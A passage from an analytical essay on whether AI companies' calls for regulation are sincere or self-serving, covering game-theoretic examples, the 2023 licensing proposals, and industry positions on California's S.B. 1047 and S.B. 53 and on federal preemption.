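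A's excuse for rushing depends on the harm being the same whether one company rushes or two. If each company that rushed added its own $15 billion of harm, a sincere A would take care even while B rushed, and would accept the loss of business. Much of the argument over whether a frightened company should simply stop is about whether its rushing adds to the harm, which the companies' motives do not settle. The excuse also requires a law that covers everyone who might rush. If a law bound A and B but not a third company, the third could get ahead of both, which is one reason DuPont preferred a treaty to an American ban.

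Whether the law is good for the public depends on how much harm rushing does. Suppose that if both companies rush, customers gain $12 billion from getting better models sooner. The next table shows, in billions of dollars, what changes when the law makes both companies take care.

| | Rushing harms nobody else | Rushing causes $15 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The two companies | +8 | +8 |
| Customers | −12 | −12 |
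| Everyone else | 0 | +15 |
| Total | −4 | +11 |

If rushing harms nobody else, the companies have used the law to form a cartel, a group of sellers who agree not to compete, and their customers pay for it. If rushing does harm others, the same law provides a public good, because it protects people who never bought anything from either company. In both cases the companies gain $8 billion, ask for the same text and may use the same words. The law is worth having if the harm exceeds $4 billion, and nobody can tell whether it does from who supports the law.

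### A safety standard as a commitment

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found a similar overlap in a formal model. Their two companies are business partners instead of rivals. One develops a general-purpose AI model, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. In the simplest version, the developer raises the product's safety from zero to β<sub>0</sub>, the specialist raises it further to β<sub>1</sub>, and the two share a revenue that grows with the final level of safety. Their profits are

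*U*<sub>developer</sub> = δ*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub>²

*U*<sub>specialist</sub> = (1 − δ)*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> determine how expensive safety is for each company. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

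If *r*, *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> all equal 1 and the companies share the revenue equally, then without regulation the developer stops at a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist at 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires at least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, each company's earnings rise to 0.25 and the product is twice as safe.

The companies could not have reached this result by agreement. Once the developer has paid to reach 0.5, the specialist does best by stopping at 0.75, which earns it 0.3125 and leaves the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it does not go to 0.5. The standard works as a commitment device, letting each company rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues point out that both companies would be willing to pay for such a rule and suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

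In the same model, a company can gain from a rule that makes the product less safe. Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist and nothing from the developer. If they still share the revenue equally, the developer now spends nothing on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without any rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, there is always some weak standard for the specialist alone that backfires like this, unless one company takes all the revenue. So a developer that wants the law to regulate only the uses of AI may be asking for a rule that shifts its safety costs onto its customers.

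The model leaves out races between laboratories and harm to people other than the companies. It assumes that a safer product earns more, so the companies already have a commercial reason to care about safety. It shows that a company with no moral concern can want a stricter rule for itself without trying to hurt a rival. In Salop and Scheffman's theory, by contrast, the company gains because its rivals' costs rise.

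### What "sincere" can mean

People can be sincere in the sense that they believe what they say, as the students in the bargaining experiments presumably did. They are sincere in a stronger sense if they would act on the belief even when doing so hurt them. One test of this is whether they would still back the rule if it cost the firm money.

Suppose the law in the example of companies A and B also requires audits that cost each company $6 billion. Each would then earn $4 billion with the law and $6 billion without it. A company that cares only about profit would now oppose the law. A company that also counts the $15 billion of harm would still support it, because it compares $4 billion with −$9 billion (6 − 15). If the audits cost only $3 billion, each company would earn $7 billion with the law, and both kinds of company would support it, so their support would not show which kind they were.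 A rule separates sincere supporters from the rest only if it costs a company more than it brings in. A company that will support a more expensive rule must be putting more weight on something other than this year's profit.

Real cases rarely offer such a clean comparison, but some come close. Philip Morris threatened to fight an FDA bill that would have removed its protection from certain lawsuits. Bullock's idea of asking Anthropic to support a strong federal bill would be a similar test for an AI company. The delays and pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 are weaker evidence, because they show that a company will accept some loss for the sake of caution but not that it would support a law that hurts it.

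A company that passes the test may still have selfish reasons, such as fear of a harsher law. Its head may also want something other than money. Art Carden, who reviewed Smith and Yandle's book for the Independent Institute, thought it should have included more about bootleggers who seek status or power, such as people who lobby for a stadium partly to have their names on the cornerstone. Similarly, an executive might give up profit to be remembered as the person who brought AI under control.

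Failing the test does not prove bad faith either. Suppose the ferry owner who lost her brother believes that her boats are the only safe ones in the harbour. She might oppose an inspection fee that would bankrupt her, since her passengers would then have to use worse boats. An executive who thinks his laboratory is the most careful one could sincerely oppose a costly rule for the same reason. But self-serving bias would also lead him to this argument. Telling the two apart would require seeing whether he supports a rule that costs the company money without weakening its position against less careful rivals, such as a tax on past profits that pays for safety research.

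Asking executives whether they would back an expensive rule is not much help. *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, by von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, reports experiments in which people who rated a task as more important when they had done well at it also cheated on maths problems, but only if they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. A questionnaire about self-deception did not identify them. An executive might likewise be certain that he would back such a rule and then, when one arrived, find an honest-looking objection to its wording.

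A company can also pass the test and be wrong about the rule. Suppose A believes that rushing would cause $15 billion of harm when it would cause none. A still supports the law with the $6 billion audits, even though the law reduces its profit by $2 billion. B, which opposed the law, also loses $2 billion, and customers lose $12 billion because better models reach them later.

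## 2023: AI executives ask for licences

A company's support for a costly rule is good evidence of sincerity only if someone can estimate what the rule would cost. The AI executives' first prominent request for regulation was too vague for such an estimate. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

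### What the executives proposed

One senator asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would also require models to pass safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape from their developer's control. Independent experts would check the results.

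Nine days later Microsoft's president endorsed the idea in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), which proposed licences at two levels. The first would cover companies that develop "highly capable" models. They would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, and have both their own staff and outsiders test each model before release. The second would cover the data centres that test or run these models. To get a licence, operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, and they might also have to check who their customers were. In September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed a similar plan by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senators who had led Altman's hearing.

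Between these proposals, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did many academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the techniques behind modern AI. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, a Reason essay about these events, Yandle linked the statement to Altman's testimony. But the statement contains no policy proposal, so a signatory could consistently oppose licences.

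### Who would have gained from a licence

Altman told the senators that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and that the rules should not slow down start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers. If Congress had set a high threshold for licensing and kept it high, small firms would have paid nothing, and OpenAI would have paid for a licence that did little to hold those firms back. Altman also said that he wanted licences for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They were "not for what these models are capable of today", so OpenAI might have paid nothing for some years either.

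A licensing requirement would probably have mattered most to a well-funded newcomer close to the frontier. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so a rule requiring six months of tests would have added little to what it already did. Suppose a newcomer has raised $600 million, spends $50 million a month, and needs a licence for its first model. A six-month wait would use up half its money while it had nothing to sell, whereas OpenAI would have kept selling its previous model.

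The threshold could also have covered more companies over time. Altman thought the easiest measure would be the computing power used in training, and said the figure might have to go up or down as algorithms improved. If training a model at the threshold cost $100 million and that cost halved every year, a company spending $12.5 million on training would need a licence after three years unless the agency raised the threshold. By then the leading models would be far larger, and the licence requirement would apply to some of the firms Altman wanted to exempt.

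He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. That might have been broader still, since quite modest models might have met the test of influence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who testified beside him, had already told the senators about research in which opinionated chatbots changed their users' views.

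Microsoft's plan was stricter on open-weight models than anything Altman described. Smith wanted highly capable models to run in licensed data centres, where someone could monitor them after release. Because a company cannot keep a model in a licensed data centre once anyone can download it, the plan would have come close to banning open-weight releases of such models. OpenAI and Microsoft would have lost little, since they mostly sold access to models on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft also rents out computing power, and the rule would have sent business to operators that could get a licence.

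Smith gave a safety reason for licensing data centres. He pointed out that people can easily move a model's parameters between countries, whereas a data centre is a large fixed site that a regulator can inspect. He also wrote that developers could choose among several licensed operators or build their own facilities. Still, the data-centre licence resembles the scrubber requirement, Yandle's example of a rule that prescribes a method as well as a result. Microsoft also offered to share its "specialized knowledge" to help governments set the threshold.

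Neither man gave a figure for the threshold, and Smith described his proposals as early ideas that needed more work. At the hearing, Altman did not say how long the agency could take to decide, whether publishing a model's parameters would need its approval, or whether GPT-4 would need a licence if it met the eventual threshold. Exempting models already on sale would have been a grandfather clause, another of Yandle's clues. These details would largely have determined who gained, so nobody could have shown in 2023 whether the licence would protect OpenAI from competition.

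### Andreessen, Ng and LeCun

Witnesses and senators raised the danger of capture at the hearing. Altman said it would be a mistake to impose a burden that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. Marcus called such a result regulatory capture and compared it to greenwashing, in which a company pretends to care about the environment. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Altman replied that he thought they already could, and that clearer laws would be good.

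Three weeks later the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's theory to the dispute in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which has a section headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he used "Baptists" for people spreading a moral panic about AI and "Bootleggers" for those who took advantage of it. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government sheltered a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source software. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which a firm would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to compete.

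Andreessen's main precedent was the reform of American banking after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but he said the big banks shaped the law and then grew even bigger. He added that some of the Baptists were also bootleggers, because universities, campaign groups and newspapers paid them to attack AI.

Yandle's theory does not support Andreessen's conclusion, because a rule that bootleggers profit from may still be good. Calling the Baptists panicked assumes that the danger is small. Andreessen argued separately that it is, and his case against regulation depends much more on that argument than on who the bootleggers are. His remark about paid campaigners is closer to Yandle's book with Smith, in which the roles of Baptist and bootlegger can mix.

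The accusation returned in October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research team and now ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were using the fear of human extinction to win rules that would damage it. He said the licensing idea combined two mistaken beliefs, that AI could wipe out humanity and that burdensome licences would make AI safer.

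Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture. He argued that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. His argument does not depend on bad motives, since open-weight models would disappear even if the three men were sincere.

### The replies, and what the accusers had at stake

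Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He said people should discuss the risks of AI more capable than humans well before anyone builds it. A few days later, Altman wrote that he supported regulation of frontier systems and opposed regulatory capture, and that governments should take care not to slow down smaller companies. He had taken the same position in the Senate, and it still left open where the threshold for regulation would be.

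Hinton had a better answer to Ng. He had left Google in May to speak freely about the danger, so the claim that big companies had invented the fear did not fit his case. Ng could fairly reply that companies can use a fear they did not invent, which is Yandle's original theory.

There was also some evidence that Altman was sincere. He told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. Marcus, who was no ally and sat next to him, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent". But a chief executive without shares can still want his company to win, and OpenAI depended on investors who expected a return, above all Microsoft. Even if Altman's fears were sincere, self-serving bias could have shaped the remedy he preferred.

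The accusers also had commercial interests. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) questioned the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture "seem to serve their own interests". Their examples included Andreessen, his firm, LeCun and the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They also listed the May hearing, where Altman himself had warned against burdening small firms.

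Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) owned shares in start-ups that a licence might have held back, and Meta was releasing open-weight models while its chief scientist defended them. a16z later repeated the bootleggers-and-Baptists argument in a piece on why policymakers fail builders, and gave the problem as its reason for building its own "policy and political program". The theory would also predict such lobbying from a company with money at stake. Having an interest in the outcome does not make either Altman or his critics wrong.

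Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how industry might capture American AI policy. Whereas Andreessen feared a cartel, these experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews they mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer the discussion towards some problems and away from others. The sample included no one from industry, so it may have leaned towards people who wanted more rules.

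### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

Evidence of capture that weakens regulation had already appeared. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied to lighten the EU AI Act, a broad AI law then under negotiation. He drew on documents he had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The Act puts its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job.

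In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. That approach would have left most of the duties with customers. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk, and it placed a smaller set of duties on their developers. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at the request of European policymakers and supported the law's aim of making AI safe.

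The documents weaken the theory that OpenAI simply wanted heavy rules that only it could afford. If that were true, it should have welcomed a strict European law, which small developers of general-purpose models would have found harder to obey. Instead, OpenAI sought relief for all developers of these models. Wei and colleagues describe a wider pattern of companies fighting the Act's regulation of general-purpose AI.

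OpenAI's defenders can point out that the two positions are compatible, since Altman told the Senate that licences were for much more powerful future systems, and GPT-3 was already an old model. But on 24 May 2023, eight days after he testified, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He was concerned that the Act might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the company's best model, as high-risk. He soon said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Still, within days of welcoming an American rule that had not yet been written, he had objected to a European one whose text would have covered his current products.

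There may be honest reasons for this. The Act's categories covered uses such as hiring and credit, and a person who fears rogue superhuman AI might think them badly suited to that danger. The pattern also fits a company that wanted to look responsible while giving up little. Later positions on actual bills are better evidence than the testimony, because bills have thresholds and penalties. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

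### Could an agency have run the scheme?

Some objections to licensing apply even if the executives asking for it are sincere. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues examined four popular proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and asked whether governments could carry them out. To issue licences, an agency must decide which models need one and what a model must do to earn it. They doubted that there were settled technical standards for these decisions, or that the government had enough experts to make them. An agency without enough experts would have to rely on the companies for advice, which would make capture more likely.

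In a remark that Yandle quotes in Reason, Smith compared an AI licence to a driving licence: "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license." A driving test works because examiners agree on what good driving is and have watched millions of people drive. At the hearing, Marcus said that the tools to detect and label misinformation did not yet exist, and Altman offered to send the senators lists of suitable tests. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked scientific expertise.

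Marcus suggested a licensing system like the FDA's approval of drugs, in which the company must make the case that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. The company would have to gather the evidence, so the agency would not have to discover every danger itself. But outside reviewers would still have to judge that evidence, and a drug trial measures something definite, such as how many patients recover. The disagreement is largely about whether tests for dangerous abilities could become as reliable as drug trials before dangerous models arrived. If not, licences might protect incumbents and reassure the public without preventing much harm.

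Guha and colleagues also warned that a rule can serve one public goal at the expense of another. A licence that kept dangerous models out of the wrong hands might also leave fewer companies to choose from. At the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether he worried about concentration. Altman replied that it had benefits as well as dangers, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. Having fewer companies also makes it easier for them to form a cartel.

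### Yandle's verdict on Altman

Yandle wrote in Reason that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" but that "it shows his hand as a potential bootlegger, too". He argued that a market sheltered by the government could benefit OpenAI because the company would help to set the standards for everyone else. He compared the licence to the printing rights that Elizabeth I gave to a member of a printers' guild to try to control what people published.

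The first half of the verdict fits the theory. Yandle never needed to know whether a particular church member was sincere, and he concedes that he does not know whether Altman is. The second half is harder to assess. "Shows his hand" suggests that Altman revealed a motive, but Yandle's only evidence is that OpenAI might benefit. By that standard, any executive whose company could meet a rule is a potential bootlegger, including one who dislikes the rule and supports it out of duty. The word "potential" makes the statement true but largely uninformative about Altman in particular.

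Yandle's older test, which looks for details that the moral aim does not require, gives more reason to suspect Microsoft than OpenAI. Altman offered an outline with few details and asked Congress to spare small firms. Smith proposed that the most capable models run in licensed data centres, and Microsoft owned some of the largest in the world. But licensing data centres had a plausible safety purpose, so it is weaker evidence of self-interest than the scrubber requirement.

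The potential bootleggers were also less united than Yandle suggested when he wrote that major AI companies "quickly roared approval" of Altman's call. At the same hearing, IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, said she did not think the country needed a new agency, and asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Google, which Yandle counts among those that answered the call, recommended spreading regulation across existing agencies. Meta's chief scientist became one of the loudest critics. Kennard's work on climate lobbying would predict this split, since a rule rarely costs every company in an industry the same.

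Congress did not pass the licensing requirement the coalition wanted. Yandle's theory is about rules that last, so the events of 2023 neither refute nor confirm it.

Yandle made one prediction that could be tested against later events. He expected regulators to prefer permanent consultation over fixed rules, with companies, campaigners and officials meeting continually. He was especially wary of regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under official supervision, because competitors might learn what each was developing and stop trying to surprise one another. Anyone can check a sandbox's rules to see whether rivals can see each other's products. Establishing what Altman wanted in May 2023 is harder, and would require private records like the Philip Morris memos. The closest equivalent from this period is the paper OpenAI sent to Brussels, in which it sought lighter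 rules for its own products.

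## 2024–2025: the companies' positions on actual bills

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced S.B. 1047 in California, where most of the leading American AI laboratories have their headquarters. Unlike the executives' proposals of 2023, the bill contained a threshold, a list of duties and a scale of penalties, so companies that had asked for regulation in general now had to decide whether they wanted this bill.

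### What S.B. 1047 would have required

In its final form, the bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs of computing power that cost more than $100 million. Probably no model on sale at the time met both conditions. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would also have come under the law, but only if it spent more than $10 million doing so, so start-ups below these thresholds would have had no obligations.

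Because a model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds, the law would have loosened as training became less expensive. Suppose training at 10²⁶ FLOPs cost $120 million in one year and half as much two years later. A newcomer could then spend $60 million to train a model as large as those that had brought the incumbents under the law, and stay exempt. The threshold Altman described in 2023 used computing power alone, so it risked the opposite, covering more and more firms over time.

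A developer above the threshold had four main duties.

- Before training, it had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down completely.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
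- From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year.
- It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $300 million of computing power, the maximum would be $30 million for the first violation and $90 million for each later one.

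CSIS notes that the bill also put obligations on computing providers and auditors, whereas the later California and New York laws bind only developers. Cloud companies would have had to check who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model, a requirement Microsoft's president had suggested in 2023. The shutdown duty was among the most controversial provisions. According to CSIS, it went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the EU AI Act, and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all leave it out.

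Still, the bill was milder than the licensing requirement Altman had asked Congress for, because it did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

### The companies' responses

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter of August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should handle frontier AI because of its importance to national security. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, and that companies could not avoid the law by leaving California, since it would apply to anyone doing business there.

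In OpenAI's defence, Altman had made his request to Congress, not to a state. That summer the company also endorsed a Senate bill that would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested models. But developers dealt with the institute voluntarily, so this bill would have required much less of OpenAI than the one it opposed. If OpenAI had objected only to regulation by a state, it would presumably have supported similar duties at the federal level.

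Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended" and Meta registered "concerns". Meta risked liability for modifications it had never seen, because it cannot control what people do with an open-weight model after downloading it. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also campaigned against the bill, although most of the companies they fund would have fallen below its $100 million threshold. They argued in part that start-ups below the threshold would still lose the models they build on if liability discouraged Meta from releasing them. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is wary of large technology companies, wrote in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that large parts of the industry had fought even this narrow measure "with all their might".

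Elon Musk, who had founded the frontier developer xAI a year earlier, said California should probably pass the bill, though he called it a tough decision. The theory of raising rivals' costs does not explain this well, because xAI planned to train models above the threshold and had less money and fewer staff than Google or OpenAI to handle the paperwork. On the other hand, Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and he risked little by posting his support on X.

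Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies also signed a public statement urging the governor to approve it, and some of them worked for firms that were lobbying against it.

### What Anthropic wanted changed

In July 2024, Anthropic registered a "support if amended" position and sent a list of requests. The table compares some of those requests with the bill's text after Wiener's August amendments.

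| Anthropic's request | The bill after the amendments |
|---|---|
| No penalties for poor safety practices before any harm has occurred | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation |
| No Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state agency | No division, but a smaller board took over some of its work |
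| Courts should consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging whether it was careful | Included |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Checks kept |

Other amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against disaster with the more familiar legal duty of reasonable care. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. The company did not endorse the bill.

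Anthropic's requests made the bill weaker, but it is harder to say whether they made it worse for the public. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, quote Amodei as saying that the "nascency" of the science of testing models was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Guha and his colleagues, who had no stake in an AI company, had raised a similar doubt about licences. If nobody knows which precautions work, an agency may require the wrong ones. But penalties after the fact, like liability, come too late to prevent the harm.

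The requests also fit badly with the Townhall argument that a company seeking an advantage would ask for audits and keep quiet about liability. In 2024 Anthropic wanted fewer duties imposed in advance and more reliance on liability for actual harm, which is close to David Sacks's position. If it was seeking an advantage, it was probably not over small firms. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023 and Meta and xAI had nothing comparable, so a duty to write and follow one would have meant more new work for them than for Anthropic.

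### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said that it could give the public a false sense of security and did not consider whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's first objection was that this bill spared small companies, whereas accusations of capture usually assume that a rule burdens small companies and spares big ones. Taken at his word, he would have preferred a law that covered more firms, including some that had celebrated the veto. Several members of Congress from his own party had also urged him to reject the bill. The industry got the result it wanted, but its opposition was one of several pressures on him, and most of the companies had given different reasons from his. After the veto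 he commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which came out in June 2025 and recommended more transparency and third-party testing.

### One federal rule, or none

Early in 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan. In March OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would give the federal government access to their models and receive relief from state laws. Google and Meta both supported preempting state laws, and Google also wanted a light federal law.

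On 8 May 2025, two years after he asked the Senate for licensing, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He also said he could not easily imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules.

Altman's second point is a reasonable argument for replacing differing state laws with one national law, but the companies asked for more than that. If ten states each passed an AI law that cost a developer $2 million a year, one national law with the same duties would cut the yearly cost from $20 million to $2 million, and the public would lose nothing. A federal law that cancelled the state laws and required nothing would also save the remaining $2 million, but at the public's expense. A company that objects only to the variety of laws should be willing to accept one strict national law. OpenAI's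 March proposal would have replaced the state laws with a voluntary arrangement, which the argument about variety doesn't justify.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a moratorium, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed for preemption of state laws. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times* as too blunt and proposed a national disclosure rule instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

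The vote shows the limits of the industry's influence in Washington. In Stigler's account, voters ignore an oil quota that costs each of them $25, but a plan to suspend every state's AI laws for a decade was easy to notice, and governors and child-safety campaigners from both parties objected. Supporters could cite competition with China, but few people outside the industry made a moral case for the moratorium. The White House kept trying, and in December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

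### S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and the super PACs

Wiener returned in 2025 with S.B. 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices, and Newsom signed it that September. OpenAI had opposed it. In an August letter to Newsom, the company asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with the federal government.

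OpenAI's request to California is better evidence about the company than its general complaints. The European code contains serious duties, and OpenAI had signed it, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that accepts the European code has a reasonable case for not repeating the work for California. But OpenAI also offered a voluntary federal agreement as an alternative, so a developer could have avoided the state's duties without taking on any others.

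Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 before it passed. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had approved it. In a study of nine frameworks, CSIS compared S.B. 53 with Anthropic's own proposal for a disclosure law, published the same year. It found that the proposal was one of the two lightest frameworks and the only one without security measures to protect a model from theft. CSIS cautions that companies may prefer light rules for flexibility rather than to do less about safety. S.B. 53 required little that Anthropic had not already offered.

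New York's RAISE Act had less support. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, also criticised the bill, partly because he thought its fines might endanger smaller companies. An incumbent trying to keep out small rivals would have no reason to raise that objection.

The industry put some of its money into elections through super PACs, American campaign organisations that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, which was announced in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its organisers modelled it on Fairshake, which cryptocurrency companies had used in the 2024 elections. Its first public target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE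 Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up two super PACs, each with tens of millions of dollars.

This spending differs from what Yandle described, since the donors mostly wanted to prevent rules and were open about it. It also makes OpenAI harder to assess, because the company was telling governments that it supported sensible regulation while its president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a campaign against a legislator who had written the RAISE Act. Brockman was free to spend his own money, and he may have thought the act was a bad law.

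### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, after Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Amodei replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He pointed out that S.B. 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium but would welcome a national standard.

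His point about S.B. 53 answers the charge that the company was trying to crush small firms, though not for firms that expect to outgrow the exemption. The claim about start-up customers is weaker, because a company can want both many customers and few competitors. Sacks's claim about the states is exaggerated. CSIS counts hundreds of state AI bills in recent years on a wide range of subjects, and Anthropic had criticised one of the few that dealt with frontier models. To support his charge, Sacks would have needed evidence that the company was quietly paying for other people's campaigns, as the gas industry did with the Sierra Club, and he offered none in his post.

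Neither man discussed the commercial advantage that seems most plausible. Wei and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who thought that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, because such a law costs them little and forces competitors up to the same level. S.B. 53 might give Anthropic this advantage over Meta or xAI.

### Which explanation fits which company

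| Company or person | Bill or proposal | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | S.B. 1047 | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Federal preemption | Requested it in return for voluntary testing |
| OpenAI | S.B. 53 | Opposed, and asked for other commitments to count as compliance |
| Anthropic | S.B. 1047 | Asked for amendments, then thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Anthropic | Ten-year moratorium | Opposed |
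| Anthropic | S.B. 53 | Endorsed |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act | Criticised |
| Google | S.B. 1047 | Opposed unless amended |
| Google | Federal preemption | Supported, with a light federal law |
| Meta | S.B. 1047 | Registered concerns |
| Meta | Federal preemption | Supported |
| Meta | S.B. 53 | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | S.B. 1047 | Supported |
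| Andreessen Horowitz | S.B. 1047 | Opposed |

None of the positions in the table looks like an attempt to keep out small firms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53 both had high thresholds, which gave companies little chance to do so. The positions show that most of the companies did not want to pay to comply with rules that applied only to them, but not how they would have responded to a strict law with a low threshold.

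OpenAI's record fits weakening best. The company asked for a mandatory licence in 2023, opposed a milder mandatory law in 2024 and proposed a voluntary scheme in 2025. Altman may have sincerely changed his mind, for instance because he had come to worry more about Chinese competition. A less flattering explanation is that he asked for regulation when it was unlikely and resisted it when it came close. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

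Google and Meta also sought weaker rules, but neither reversed its position. In 2023 Google had recommended using existing agencies, and Meta's chief scientist had opposed licences from the start. Andreessen Horowitz has been just as consistent. Musk's support for S.B. 1047 looks sincere because the bill would have cost his company money, though a single post is weak evidence.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It endorsed a bill that would cost it little, which a company interested only in profit might also have done, and it softened a bill that would have cost it more. Its opposition to the moratorium is better evidence of its motives, because ten years without state laws would have saved it money and opposing the plan put it at odds with the White House. But a company that markets itself as careful may still gain customers and recruits from such a dispute.

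### From entry barriers to weakening

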